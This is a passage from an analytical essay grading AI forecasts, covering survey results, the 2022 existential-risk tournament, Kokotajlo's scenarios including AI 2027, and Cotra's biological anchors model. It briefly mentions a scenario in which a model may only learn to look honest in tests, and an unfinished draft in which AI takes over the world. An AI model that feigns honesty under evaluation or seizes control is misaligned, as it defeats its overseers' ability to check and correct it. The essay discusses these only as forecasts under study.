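Dillon did find some specific errors. The typical forecast implied that about 17 of the 41 developments would happen, and 11 did. For 16 questions about quantities, the community gave ranges that it thought had a 50% chance of containing the result. About eight results should have fallen within those ranges, but only two did. A later study could check whether forecasters still make these errors, but it would need different questions.

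### Easier and harder questions

A forecaster's score can rise or fall without any change in skill, because some questions are easier than others and somebody has to choose them. In 2019 the State of AI Report predicted that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles that year. The leader, Waymo, drove 1.45 million. The report made two clearly riskier predictions in 2025. One was that a video game generated by AI in real time would be the most-watched title on the streaming site Twitch. The other was that President Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional, all within about a year.

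Suppose that every year, 80% of the report's forecasts on easy questions are right, and 30% of those on hard ones. The average score would be 60% with six easy questions and four hard ones, and 45% with three easy and seven hard. These are the report's scores for 2024 and 2025, so making three of the ten questions harder could explain the whole fall.

The authors say they prefer risky predictions, because predicting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing". That is sensible if the aim is an interesting report, but it makes the scores hard to compare. The predictions have no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or tell a bold guess from a safe one. The list for 2027 ranges from American AI companies launching cyberdefence products to "AGI 2027", with no test for whether artificial general intelligence has arrived. The authors could fix much of this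 by asking a few outsiders to estimate each prediction's probability on the day they publish it. Readers could then compare the number of correct predictions with the number the outsiders expected.

Grading only the questions that have resolved also skews the results, because it leaves out events that are running late and haven't happened yet. Dillon looked at 41 Metaculus questions about when something would happen in AI. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters expected, which made AI seem to be moving faster than they had predicted. When Dillon included the unresolved questions, he found five events that forecasters had given at least a 75% chance of happening by then, and only two of them had happened.

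### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 that asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited 421 respondents, mainly through social media and a newsletter. Most had five years or less of experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

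| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; an expert solution scores 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
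| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about the five benchmarks, or standard tests. They were very close on two and missed the other three by 7 to 20 points. Their accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a reported score of about 24%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, note that this was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards gave forecasts that were somewhat too high, and the two errors largely cancelled out in the combined median.

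Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. So did AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI progress, which predicted 85% by mid-2025 when the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The forecasters' predictions for Cybench were much too low, but the survey's organisers had told them that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%.

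Outdated information also explains some of the error on revenue. The $4.7 billion figure relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI thinks the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion, which was a 4.8-fold increase. On public concern, a forecast of "no change" would have been much more accurate than the median forecast.

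Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On each question except revenue, 70% to 87% of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did. Having hundreds of respondents doesn't make up for having so few questions, because one surprise can make almost everyone wrong at once.

The survey also asked about OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models would be without safeguards. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating, which covers acting without human control, would do the same. Both rose. The median forecaster gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. OpenAI replaced the rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that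 this question would be impossible to grade, but Epoch AI's final table counts it as a yes. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26 if that question is included, slightly worse than always saying 50%, and 0.14 if it is left out. A fourth question, on persuasion, was not graded because OpenAI stopped rating it.

Several of these questions matter for strategy. AI systems that do well at AI research could speed up their own development, so RE-Bench bears on how fast advanced AI will come. But its problems are well defined and give quick feedback, and a high score doesn't mean that companies can automate their research. Revenue pays for the computing power behind the next systems. The danger ratings bear on the risk, and public concern affects what governments will do. Forecasters were closest on FrontierMath, which is probably the least useful question for deciding what to do about AI,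 and furthest off on revenue and public concern.

Survey respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Asking the same questions again

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists benchmarks, revenue and public opinion among its topics, so researchers will be able to compare at least some answers with those for 2025. The forecasts are for the end of 2026, and the organisers have not yet published results.

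The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, even though her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was too low and she was too optimistic on nearly every benchmark. In a post that the Centre for Effective Altruism republished on its forum, her median forecast for revenue by December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20% chance that it would be below $60 billion and a 20% chance that it would be above $300 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone at about $105 billion by August. Her median will probably be too low again, although the result may well fall between $60 billion and $300 billion.

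Cotra also forecast the longest software task that an AI system would complete about half the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she explains that the past trend implied a little under 20 hours, and that she raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. By March she thought 24 was clearly too low. If it was, her forecast will still have been closer than the one implied by the past trend.

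In August, Cotra graded ten other forecasts in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). They covered five tasks that she thought AI would probably manage by the end of the year and five that it probably would not. AI had clearly done two of the easier five, playing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Others were hard to judge. For example, AI had proved new theorems but might not have been able to write the papers about them without help. She estimates that AI is reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. She was too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025 and too cautious about capabilities in 2026, so her errors don't yet show a simple bias that she could correct.

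Asking the same question every year reduces differences in difficulty but doesn't remove them. Revenue growth may be easier to predict in one year than in another, and the date of the forecast matters too. Thirteen people on Metaculus answered the 2025 revenue question, and their estimate at one point was $29.9 billion, close to the final $30.4 billion. But they could revise it until the end of the year, as the companies' figures came out. Forecasters in the 2026 survey had just seen revenue grow almost fivefold. If they do better this time, it may simply be because they had better evidence to extrapolate from.

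The consultancy McKinsey also repeats a question about AI and jobs in its yearly survey of businesses. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce, but a year later only 14% reported a reduction, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. In 2026, 39% expected a reduction over the next year. Respondents may have failed to learn from the earlier error, or they may have been responding sensibly to better AI. The 2027 answers will be only the second test of these forecasts.

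## Whether accurate short-run forecasts vouch for long-run strategic views

Nobody can yet grade a forecast of how dangerous AI will be in 2100. People deciding whose long-run views to trust often look at short-run records instead, assuming that someone who forecast next year's test scores well will also judge the larger questions well. The best check on this assumption so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which includes Philip Tetlock, ran it from June to October 2022.

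### The 2022 tournament

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and the others in biological, nuclear or climate risks or in threats to humanity generally. Participants had 172 questions to forecast, some about the next two or three years and others about dates as late as 2100. Everyone first forecast alone, then debated in a team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Finally, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and everyone debated and forecast again. The organisers could not yet check forecasts about 2100, so for distant questions they rewarded participants for predicting what others would answer.

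Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually worried about extinction.

The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

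By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Result in AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
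| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so, and both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

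Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse. Their average score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of participants.

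But individual participants failed to beat either of two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and mechanical rules do well on those. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, over five times the gap between the groups. Even the median probably only just beat "no change", and it did not beat "the trend continues".

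### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with how much risk they saw by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were about as worried about AI as everybody else.

So short-run scores in this tournament give no reason to accept either the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk or the experts' high ones. Accurate forecasters may still be better at judging the long run. The correlation compares accuracy with beliefs, because nobody knows which beliefs about 2100 are correct. Suppose the true risk is 1%, and the best forecasters all estimate close to 1% while the worst estimate anything from 0.01% to 30%. The best forecasters know more, but if the bad guesses fall evenly on either side of 1%, the correlation will still be about zero.

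Luck also hides real relationships. With 38 questions, a participant's score depends a good deal on chance. Statisticians describe this with a number called reliability, which is the correlation they would expect between people's scores on two comparable sets of questions. Unreliable scores shrink a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

If the reliability here were 0.3 (an invented figure), a true correlation of 0.25 would show up as about 0.14. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so the true correlation would probably not be detectable in the tournament's data.

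The estimates of extinction risk are noisy too. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, asking for odds instead of percentages made people's estimates about a million times lower. Superforecasters are more used to small probabilities and are probably less affected by the format.

The participants were also all fairly good forecasters, so the tournament can't show whether a very poor forecaster's views about 2100 deserve less weight. Similarly, height is a poor guide to who scores the most among professional basketball players, but it still matters when a team decides whom to recruit.

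Mixing questions from several fields is also a problem. The questions about unlikely events rewarded participants who expected little change, while the AI questions rewarded those who expected rapid progress. If people who expect little change also worry less about AI, the two effects could cancel out in the combined score. Scores on the AI questions alone would be more relevant, but they would depend even more on luck because there are so few questions.

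*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different measure of skill. It surveyed experts on digital minds (computer systems with experiences of their own) and scored each expert on predicting how the others would answer two questions. These scores were mostly unrelated to what the experts believed. The main exception was that experts who predicted better expected the population of digital minds to grow faster. Their scores had a correlation of −0.365 with the number of years they thought digital minds would take to match a trillion humans in capacity for welfare. But the study compared the scores with every other item in the survey, and some of those correlations would look strong by chance. Predicting colleagues' answers is also a different skill from being right, as the study cautions.

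A simpler reason that benchmark forecasts may be a poor guide to long-run views is that people can interpret the same scores differently. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, who expects advanced AI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. They differ largely over how much a high benchmark score means. Two such people could forecast identical scores for the next five years, both be exactly right, and still disagree about 2040. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast somewhat higher scores than the others but were no more accurate.

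### Forecasts graded after 25 years

Forecasters' short-run records have sometimes been a good guide to their longer forecasts on the same subject. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues graded the forecasts after the last ones resolved in 2022 (*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, 2023).

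Experts on nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034 across the three periods, compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters, and they were ahead at both five and 25 years. Experts on borders did no better than the others, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. Everyone's errors also grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast on borders as on proliferation. This is some reason to trust experts' long-run forecasts more in subjects where their shorter ones have beaten those of non-experts.

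The study is small, though, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. The forecasts for different periods also overlap. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998, so anyone who expected this in 1997 got credit for the same event at 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, while AI has changed very fast.

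The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war. The proliferation experts put it at 11% over 25 years and the others put it at 18%. No nuclear war occurred, so the experts scored better. But the two groups' estimates for 100 years were almost the same, at 40% and 42%, so the experts' better record doesn't help anyone choose between long-run estimates.

The experts' better record also depended on there being no nuclear war. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse than the others, 0.85 against 0.73. People who give the lowest probability to an AI catastrophe will likewise have the best scores every year until one happens.

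### Comparing 2022 with 2025

Forecasters seem to have got much better at predicting AI between the tournament and the AI Digest survey for 2025. Both groups in the tournament made forecasts about AI that were clearly too low. The median benchmark forecasts in the survey were mostly close, with misses in both directions.

But the tournament and the survey had different participants. The tournament's superforecasters had built their records mostly in geopolitics, and many of its experts worked on other risks. The survey's respondents followed AI closely enough to volunteer, and three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. If the survey's respondents had forecast AI in 2022, they might have done well then too.

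The survey's forecasts also covered only about one year, while the tournament's AI forecasts covered up to three. Suppose a forecaster expects scores on a test to rise by 10 points a year, and they actually rise by 20. After one year she is off by 10 points, and after three years by 30. Her misunderstanding of AI is the same in both cases, but anyone comparing the two errors would conclude that she had improved.

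The questions also differed. Both sets included mathematics, but the tournament asked when AI would win an olympiad medal, while the survey asked what percentage AI would score on FrontierMath. The published results also use different scales. A group can give a result a probability of only 20% and still have a median forecast quite close to it.

Finally, the survey's respondents had a clear trend to extrapolate. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but by the end of 2024 people had watched language models improve rapidly for two years. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 raised the best reported score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. Respondents who extrapolated recent progress would have been using the rule that individual tournament participants had failed to beat in 2022.

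A fairer comparison would ask the same groups about the same tests more than once. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt did something close to this between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, reports that AI experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated progress on MATH and other tests at first. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

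The researchers had just seen AI exceed almost everyone's forecasts, so new evidence could explain their improvement. But superforecasters could read about the same results and didn't adjust enough. The researchers may have understood better why scores had jumped, or known of unpublished work. Either way, their improvement is better evidence of learning than the comparison between 2022 and 2025, though it covers only two years and a few tests.

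### What repeated surprises imply

Someone could still argue that repeated surprises in the same direction should lower trust in a group's long-run views. If AI keeps progressing faster than a group expects, the group probably has a wrong picture of AI, and its beliefs about 2100 depend on that picture too. A rational forecaster would raise her forecasts until they were too high about as often as too low.

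This is a good argument, and the tournament's AI results give a rough idea of how much weight it deserves. Experts gave the MATH result a probability of 21.4% and superforecasters 9.3%, so it favours the experts' picture of AI progress by a factor of 2.3. The factors for the other three results are 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the results were independent, the factors would multiply to about 65. But the same advances in language models contributed to all four, so they are closer to a single surprise, which would favour the experts by a factor of about 2.8 (the geometric mean of the four). The right figure is probably between 2.8 and 65. Steinhardt's results don't add much, because they cover part of the same period and also include MATH.

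Even a factor of 65 would mostly concern how fast AI improves. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 gave advanced AI a 75% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 0.5% chance of causing extinction if it did. Her overall estimate was 0.75 × 0.5%, or about 0.38%, the same as the median superforecaster's. If the surprises convince her that advanced AI will certainly arrive, her estimate rises only to 0.5%. To reach the AI experts' 3%, she would have to change her mind about how dangerous advanced AI is. Benchmark scores are weak evidence about that, though they have some bearing because people would have less time to make AI safe if it arrived in 2035 instead of 2085.

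Superforecasters expected too much progress on climate, so their mistakes about AI don't seem to come from a general habit of expecting too little change.

People who forecast when advanced AI will arrive have not always been surprised in the same direction, either. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* tracks a number of these forecasters and shows that they mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. Anyone who concluded from the first two years that new evidence would keep favouring earlier dates would have been wrong in 2025.

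The surprises are therefore a good reason to discount what superforecasters believed in 2022 about the pace of AI, but a much weaker reason to discount their estimates of extinction risk.

The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded FHI, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by a factor of nine if he has, but the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99/0.91) if he hasn't. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years view long-run risk differently from those who don't.

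## Scenarios and models of AI progress checked against events

Some forecasters describe a whole sequence of events instead of answering separate questions. Writing such a scenario takes more strategic judgement than predicting a test score, because the forecaster has to decide how technology, companies and governments will affect each other. Scenarios are also harder to grade, since they rarely include probabilities and a long one is bound to get something wrong.

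Two scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo and a mathematical model by Ajeya Cotra are among the most discussed forecasts about AI, partly because people think much of their content has held up.

### Kokotajlo's scenario from 2021

Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He predicted what would happen in 2022, then predicted each later year through 2026 by assuming his earlier predictions had come true. In his scenario, companies train ever larger language models and sell chatbots that people find fun but shallow. By 2025, companies focus less on making models larger than on letting them work longer before answering. In 2026, AI assistants become useful for serious work.

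The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped Kokotajlo write AI 2027, claimed in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed some exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to match people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He had also expected a wave of AI propaganda that didn't come.

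In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader checked the scenario more systematically, finding 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and scoring each as wrong (0), partly right or unclear (1), or right (2).

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | **19** | **9** | **7** |

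(The published totals for the last two columns are 8 and 6, but the yearly counts add up to 9 and 7.) The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected when each year of the story builds on the last.

The reader also rated each prediction's difficulty, from 1 for something generally known in 2021 to 5 for something with no trend to base it on. Every wrong prediction was rated at least 3 for difficulty, so Kokotajlo's clear mistakes were on speculative claims. His predictions averaged 1.43 out of 2 for correctness, although the yearly counts imply 1.34. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 on the same scale in an earlier report. Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average, so the comparison is weak evidence of who was the better forecaster.

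This grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Some of the predictions are vague, such as "the hype is building". The reader also changed some scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo on AI 2027 at the time. Another grader could easily reach different verdicts. For example, the reader counted the claim that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024 as one of Kokotajlo's most impressive hits. Clara Collier (2026), who interviewed Kokotajlo for the magazine Asterisk in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, called it a miss because some companies did train bigger ones, and he accepted that.

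He told Collier that he had also overestimated how quickly companies would build new chip factories, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years in the predictions he got right. He thinks he was probably wrong about propaganda, but he isn't sure, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. The reader had the impression that he predicted technology better than its effects on society. The State of AI Report is, by its own assessment, also weakest on social effects.

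Even if all of the essay's predictions had been correct, that would not have settled what to do about AI. Kokotajlo later explained that when he wrote the essay, he thought advanced AI would probably arrive by about 2029, and that in his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes over the world. But he noticed that many readers who expected advanced AI to be more than 20 years away had found the story up to 2026 quite plausible.

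### AI 2027 and its pace

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027 in April 2025. In this scenario, AI systems take over programming at a leading company in early 2027. They then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, arrives about a year later.

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025, mainly using a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that a quantity moved as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, if the scenario has a company reaching a certain revenue six months after publication, and the company takes twelve months, the multiplier is 0.5.

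OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, whereas the scenario's leading company reached that value in June. Progress on software repairs was much slower than predicted. The multipliers averaged about 65% by category, with a range of 58% to 66% depending on the method.

Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The result is higher because seven of the 15 are about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The AI Futures Project prefers the average by category. It argues that the main uncertainty is how capable AI will be with a given amount of computing power, so computing power shouldn't count for almost half of the grade. The group chose the less flattering number, but both averages are defensible, so anyone grading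 a scenario should pick one before the results come in.

It is sometimes unclear what AI 2027 predicted. METR, a research organisation, tracks the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete 80% of the time. By early 2026 this length had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model behind AI 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the scenario's original graph, which contained an error.

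How much AI speeds up AI research is probably the quantity that matters most to the scenario, and it's also one of the hardest to measure. The forecast for it received a low grade mainly because the forecasters now think they overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, so the whole curve started too high. METR's first randomised trial found that programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. A later METR study estimated a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which is probably too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 times in an April 2026 survey. The settings differ, but estimates this far apart make it hard to grade a scenario that depends on this number.

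The 65% result for 2025 was close to the pace Kokotajlo's own median implied, so it doesn't mean that the authors were 35% wrong. Before publication, his median for the start of rapid, AI-driven progress had already slipped from 2027 to 2028, but the authors kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year. Mid-2027 was about 2.25 years after publication and mid-2028 about 3.25, so his median implied roughly 2.25/3.25, or 69%, of the scenario's pace. Other authors had later medians and should have expected even slower progress.

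### The 2026 revisions

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Changes in method may explain part of the increase. The group dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where progress had been slow, and the computing predictions for late 2025, where it had mostly been on schedule. It also began making separate estimates of how much public and internal AI systems speed up research.

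The group uses the new pace to re-estimate the scenario's dates. The scenario has AI replacing human programmers at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take 1.75/0.75, or about 2.3 years, and happen in mid-2027. At 60%, it would happen in early 2028. These estimates assume that the second half of the scenario will be delayed by the same proportion as the first, even though the second half depends on AI doing research, which has hardly begun to matter in the first.

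Like many other forecasters, AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates in 2025 and back to earlier ones in 2026. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for when AI would replace programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The scenario's biggest quantitative miss was public concern about AI. The survey the group had chosen to track it showed no rise, although the group suspects it chose a poor measure. Another clear miss was the prediction that in mid-2026 the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and make computing power a top priority. The group, whose members say they are not China experts, thinks it would have heard if this had happened. It was about right that Chinese models would be six months behind the best American ones, as the measured gap was about seven. But it expected the leading American company to be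 three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, and by early 2026 it put the lead at two months at most.

In the scenario, whether AI turns against people depends on whether the AI systems are aligned, meaning that they have the goals their developers intended. Nobody could grade the scenario's claims about this. In the part for late 2025, a company trains a model to be honest, and its safety researchers can't tell whether the model has honesty as a goal or has only learned to look honest in tests. The AI Futures Project could check that real companies publish rules for their models and that models still flatter users, but it couldn't check what goals the models have, because researchers still have no reliable way to find out.

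The two scenarios don't show whether Kokotajlo's judgement has improved. Different people graded them, counting right and wrong claims for one and comparing the predicted pace of progress with the actual pace for the other. He underestimated AI capabilities somewhat in 2021 and predicted too fast a pace in 2025. He told Collier that AI 2027 was easier in that it covered fewer years, but harder in that it covered more technological change.

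### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra released a draft report on when AI will transform the world. People call it "biological anchors" because she used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system capable of this. One anchor is the computation a human brain performs, and another is the computation all animal brains have performed over evolutionary history. According to Epoch AI, she spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and left 10% for the possibility that they are all much too low.

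The rest of the model estimates how much computation developers will have:

effective computation = money spent × computation per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

An algorithm that halves the computation needed to train a system doubles developers' effective computation. According to a summary posted under Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*, she assumed that computation per dollar would double every 2.5 years and that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years. The model's forecast is the date when effective computation passes the requirement, and her median was around 2050.

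In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander uses a report card by John Crox to compare the inputs to Cotra's model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Crox was grading Tom Davidson's later version of the model, but most of his criticisms also apply to Cotra's. The forecasts for spending and the price of computation were fairly close. The forecast for algorithmic efficiency was far too low, at 30% growth a year when the actual rate was about 200%. Overall, effective computation grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with an expected 3.6.

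Alexander estimates that getting from the AI of 2020 to human-level AI would take about a trillionfold increase in effective computation.

| Assumptions | Growth per year | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected growth, with algorithms at 30% | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| Same, with algorithms at 68% | 4.7× | 18.0 |
| Same, with algorithms at 200% | 8.3× | 13.1 |
| All inputs corrected | 10.7× | 11.7 |

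Correcting the algorithms alone removes more than eight of the ten years between the first row and the last. (Growth slows down in Cotra's full model, which helps explain why her date was later than the early 2040s.)

Alexander calls her conclusion "twenty years too late" because it is later than forecasters now expect, but no event has confirmed this yet. Only the inputs can be checked against events so far, and the figure for algorithmic progress is itself an estimate. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected to one such estimate because it started from models whose developers had used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms, and an unusually inefficient starting point makes progress look faster.

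### Whether Cotra could have avoided the error

Cotra's main source on algorithms was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that matching a well-known image-recognition system from 2012 took 44 times less computation in 2019, so the requirement had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers had been working directly on that one narrow test, while transformative AI might need progress on several problems at once.

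If she had used the paper's 68% unchanged, the time in the table would have fallen only from 21.6 years to 18, so most of the error came from the evidence. Image recognition at the 2012 level was an easy task, one where researchers have already found most of the improvements. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between such tasks and hard ones.

There were some warnings, though. Hernandez and Brown also reported faster gains for some transformers, the type of system behind today's language models. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and that there was "massive room for judgment". The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted her remark about time and pointed out that her forecast relied on a single paper about image recognition.

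This was only an aside in Nostalgebraist's criticism. The main complaint was that the model rested on little more than the assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper. Alexander thinks this complaint was wrong, since that assumption turned out not to be the weak point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued that the whole method was flawed because a new approach to AI would probably make the calculation irrelevant well before 2050. Alexander credits him with rightly expecting earlier dates, even though no such approach has appeared.

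Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had two more years of data and guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also criticised her for using single values instead of ranges for inputs such as this one. This criticism is probably the strongest argument that her error was avoidable. Nobody in 2020 had good grounds for 200%, but one paper on one task didn't justify confidence in 30% either. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast, and a wide range for algorithmic progress would have raised that chance. Hindsight weakens this judgement, because anyone making it now knows which input was wrong.

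Holden Karnofsky defended the report in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive. The report has done better when read that way, because earlier dates don't contradict a claim that transformative AI will probably arrive this century. But they would still leave anyone who planned around 2050 with less time to prepare than expected.

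### Choosing forecasts after the fact

People discuss these three forecasts because something in them turned out impressively right, but with enough forecasters, somebody will always do that well by chance. If 1,000 people each made five yes-or-no predictions about AI by guessing at even odds, each person's chance of getting all five right would be (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, so about 31 people would have a perfect record. Those 31 would get attention, and most people would forget the other 969.

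Suppose that ten of the 1,000 have real skill and are right 90% of the time. About six of the ten will get all five right, along with about 31 of the 990 who are guessing. Someone with a perfect record then has a 16% chance of being skilled, compared with 1% for a person picked at random, but the record is still probably luck.

Forecasts of AI based on computing power have produced very different dates from the same basic method. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same method and predicted the late 2020s. If AI reaches human level by 2030, people will credit Legg and Kurzweil with foresight and seldom mention Moravec's first date. Kokotajlo already cites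 Legg as someone who was right.

Luck of this sort explains less of Kokotajlo's record. He made 35 predictions rather than five, and some were difficult. Hardly anyone else wrote a scenario that detailed in 2021, so people didn't pick his from a thousand similar ones. He challenged future critics to produce a more accurate one they had written that year. But the 35 predictions aren't independent, since many follow from the idea that language models would keep improving and that companies would make money from them. People also picked his essay from a great many looser predictions in blog posts, talks and interviews.

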